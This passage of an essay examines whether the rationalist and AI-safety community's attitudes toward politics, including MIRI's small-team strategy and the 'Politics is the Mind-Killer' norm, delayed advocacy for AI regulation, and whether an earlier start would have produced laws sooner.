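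People were harder to find. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a small pool of researchers who worked almost alone for close to a decade. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had considered them "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, another researcher, compared the suspicion they faced to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

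These attitudes may have contributed to this isolation. In 2013 Karnofsky urged MIRI to build a large academic field, but Yudkowsky preferred a small team that he had trained himself. If MIRI had spent those years winning over professors, the AI societies might have given the White House a different answer. If so, neglecting universities delayed advocacy more than neglecting politicians did. Still, academics would have been hard to persuade that superintelligence was close enough to worry about when the best systems could do only narrow tasks.

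A lack of political skill was also an obstacle. One participant in the 2023 thread thought the community was doing astonishingly well for "a bunch of contrarian weirdos with below-average social skills". But organisations can hire people with the skills they lack, and MIRI did so when it wanted to reach the public. The shortage of skill therefore resulted partly from what the leaders thought worth doing.

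The wish to avoid politics was also common among technologists who had no connection with LessWrong. In Obama's *Wired* interview (excerpted in Alberto 2016), Joi Ito, the head of the MIT Media Lab, said that many of the young men building AI were more comfortable talking to computers than to human beings. He said they hoped general AI would spare them "all the messy stuff like politics and society". If programmers tend to feel this way, a community that recruited programmers would probably have had some aversion to politics whatever Yudkowsky had written.

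### What each attitude predicts

The most direct statement of the delay claim is a comment that a reader called JWS left under Barnett's essay in November 2023. JWS listed four reasons why people worried about AI had not expected a political response:

- Rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area were technology-loving libertarians who assumed that the government did not know what it was doing and would not act.
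- "Politics is the Mind-Killer" had aged worse than perhaps any other rationalist idea.
- People expected AI to arrive soon and take off too fast for governments to matter.
- They treated the danger as a purely technical problem.

JWS admitted that the first was an overly broad stereotype. Lukas Finnveden, another reader, asked what influence the 2007 essay was supposed to have had, since its position seemed quite measured. JWS replied that people had taken it too far, as a norm of ignoring politics altogether, and suspected that "latent libertarianism" had contributed. JWS acknowledged relying on social experience and intuition.

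Dates and comparisons between groups provide a better test than anyone's memory.

The mind-killer norm explains little about what the organisations did. If it had caused the delay, interest in advocacy should have fallen after the essay appeared in 2007 and recovered once the norm weakened, but neither happened. MIRI was already keeping to technical work before the essay, and Yudkowsky had drafted his case for a small team in 2006. When MIRI turned to policy in 2023, LessWrong still discouraged political posts. The norm may well have put off individuals, including the author who in 2019 blamed it for a late start in policy work.

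**Distrust of government.** Barnett found JWS's explanation odd because he shared some of the libertarian outlook, and it led him to expect that governments would regulate a frightening new technology by default, though often badly. He quoted Yudkowsky himself on "the many silent deaths of regulation", meaning people who die because rules keep useful inventions from them. Someone who expects too many clumsy rules has a good reason to get involved early and improve them. Distrust therefore leads people to stay away only if they expect governments to do nothing or think nobody can influence what governments do.

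People who feared AI but didn't share this distrust asked for rules somewhat earlier. Musk called for regulation in 2017, and the Future of Life Institute lobbied the European Union over its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. That puts them roughly two to six years ahead of MIRI. But there was little of this activity, and others with a fairly high opinion of government held back. Carrick Flynn, for example, expected policy to matter enormously but still advised people in 2017 not to propose anything concrete yet.

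**The expectation that a small team would decide the outcome** fits MIRI best. One would expect an organisation that relies on its own technical work to turn to politics when that work fails, and MIRI did so within about three years of admitting failure.

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* traces the expectation to what Barnett calls "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the belief that society would hardly react to AI until it was too late. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described a team that takes some new insights into a basement and comes out with an AI that can reprogram itself, a scenario in which voters would have no chance to respond. Some people assumed inattention even if progress was gradual. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, imagined an AI-made virus that killed about a thousand people and dropped out of the news as quickly as an oil spill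 does. Stefan Schubert objected that people would react much more strongly to harm from a new, poorly understood technology that became more powerful every year.

The expectation of an intelligence explosion is a forecast about technology, so whether it counts as an attitude to politics is partly a matter of definition. The claim that such attitudes delayed advocacy is strong for MIRI if the forecast counts as one of them, but loses its best evidence if the forecast is a rival explanation. Either way, the forecast cannot explain every case. A participant in the 2023 thread said that most people worried about AI had at first expected a sudden explosion, though this was less clear in recent years, and doubted that this expectation had been the central factor. Paul Christiano had long expected gradual progress, and he did not become a lobbyist either.

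The fear that political engagement would backfire best explains how effective altruists acted between 2017 and 2022, when they had money and contacts in Washington. People with this fear would be expected to study policy and advise officials quietly but avoid asking for laws, which closely matches what effective altruists did. But they were hardly averse to politics in the sense that critics usually mean, since many of them were building careers in government.

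The most important rival explanation is probably that people believed powerful AI was decades away. According to one participant in the thread, most people believed this until 2020, when GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, surprised them while the pandemic was already distracting them. If this explanation is right, people should have become more active as AI improved, whatever they thought of politics. Hinton and Bengio did not get their political views from LessWrong, yet their prominent warnings also came in 2023, the year MIRI changed course. A cause common to all of them, such as much better language models, explains this timing more simply than the rationalists' attitudes do.

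Long timelines do not justify waiting, though, if political movements take decades to build, as Yudkowsky said they do. Anyone who agreed with him and expected superintelligence in 2045 should have started a movement by about 2015. Long timelines alone therefore do not explain why worried people did not start one. Their attitudes toward politics, such as the belief that a movement would fail or do harm, could help explain it.

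Several of these causes would have been enough by themselves to delay advocacy. Even if rationalists had admired governments in 2010, they would still have been a few dozen people with little money, warning about a danger that most experts dismissed. Removing the fear of backfire would have made more difference by 2019, because money was available by then. The claim that these attitudes delayed advocacy is therefore much stronger for the last four years of the period than for the first fifteen.

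### A delay in advocacy and a delay in law

Even if advocates started late, that may not have delayed laws. Suppose that legislators will not limit AI until the public can see what it does, which happens in 2023. Suppose also that advocates need some years of groundwork to find allies, draft bills and earn officials' trust. A law becomes possible once the public can see what AI does and the groundwork is done. The table compares a start in 2015 with one in 2023, using invented periods of groundwork.

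| Groundwork needed | Earliest law after a 2015 start | Earliest law after a 2023 start | Delay in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years |
| 5 years | 2023 | 2028 | 5 years |
| 10 years | 2025 | 2033 | 8 years |

Starting eight years late delays the law by eight years only if the groundwork takes at least that long. If advocates can do it quickly, most of the earlier years would have been spent waiting for public support. But a few years could still be decisive. If AGI arrives around 2032, as MIRI's researchers expected in 2023, and the groundwork takes ten years, only the early start would produce a law in time.

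Advocates would also have met less resistance if they had started earlier. In 2015 no AI company was paying for election campaigns against regulation, and few businesses depended on AI. Advocates who began in 2023 soon faced opponents with tens of millions of dollars.

On the other hand, anyone writing a law in 2015 would have had to guess what dangerous AI would look like. When White House officials asked researchers in 2016 for signs that general AI was approaching, one suggestion was a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person. Language models that could write essays and computer programs arrived first, so a law that applied only once such a robot existed would have missed them.

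Barnett feared hasty rules for a similar reason. A 1998 US copyright law, for example, made it illegal to get around digital locks even when the copying itself was legal, and some critics think it discouraged cryptography research around the world. Barnett expected strong AI rules to come anyway, so he wanted effective altruists to work on making them good rather than campaign for more.

This objection applies mainly to passing a detailed law early. An organisation that had spent 2015 to 2022 getting to know legislators could have rewritten its proposals when ChatGPT appeared, and its contacts would still have been useful.

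As Barnett predicted, governments have been willing to regulate AI without much prompting from rationalists. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But one of Barnett's readers, Harrison Durland, worried that American action would be slow or too weak, and that politicians would move on to the next crisis. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Barnett gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that by 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements to test the most powerful models for deception, which could still happen.

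More than three years of open advocacy have not yet produced a federal law limiting superintelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its alarming 2025 forecast, was still arguing for a slowdown, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Someone who believes the early rationalists' attitudes delayed advocacy can argue that this groundwork should have been finished by now. A sceptic can reply that if so much advocacy has achieved so little under good conditions, a few lobbyists in 2016 would have achieved less.

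Shulman later gave a reason on the EA Forum why public attention had not quickly led to limits on AI. Impressive AI, he wrote, makes people more afraid of a disaster but also more afraid of falling behind. Most of what governments had done by then, such as restricting chip exports, came from the fear of falling behind. He had changed his mind only a little since 2022. He was most impressed that AI experts and some companies had publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction, although he thought many of them favoured moving fast while watching for better evidence of danger.

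The most promising test is the European Union, where the Future of Life Institute lobbied before ChatGPT was released. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers general-purpose systems, as the institute had wanted. This suggests that a small group could have influenced a major law before 2023, at least where legislators were already writing one. But ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, so legislators might have included those provisions without the institute's lobbying.

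### Evidence that would decide the matter

Correspondence from before 2023 would help most with the question of motive. If MIRI or a large funder turned down a proposal for a lobbying campaign, the reasons given in the reply would be much better evidence than people's memories now. A reply that governments are hopeless would support the claim that these attitudes delayed advocacy, while a reply that AI was thirty years away would suggest that long timelines were the reason. If the archives contain hardly any such proposals, the community may not have thought of lobbying, as one participant in the thread suspected. Its attitudes could still be the cause, but that would be much harder to prove.

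Ed Felten and Terah Lyons, former officials who helped lead the White House group behind the 2016 report, would know whether a concrete proposal, such as a requirement to report very large AI projects, could have been taken seriously. They could also confirm whether Obama asked about Bostrom's book.

Historians could test whether early lobbying would have worked by comparing successive drafts of the EU's AI Act with the Future of Life Institute's letters and meetings. If legislators adopted the institute's wording before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, early advocacy could change a law, and the community probably missed similar chances by being absent from other capitals. If legislators showed no interest until 2023, starting earlier would probably have achieved much less.
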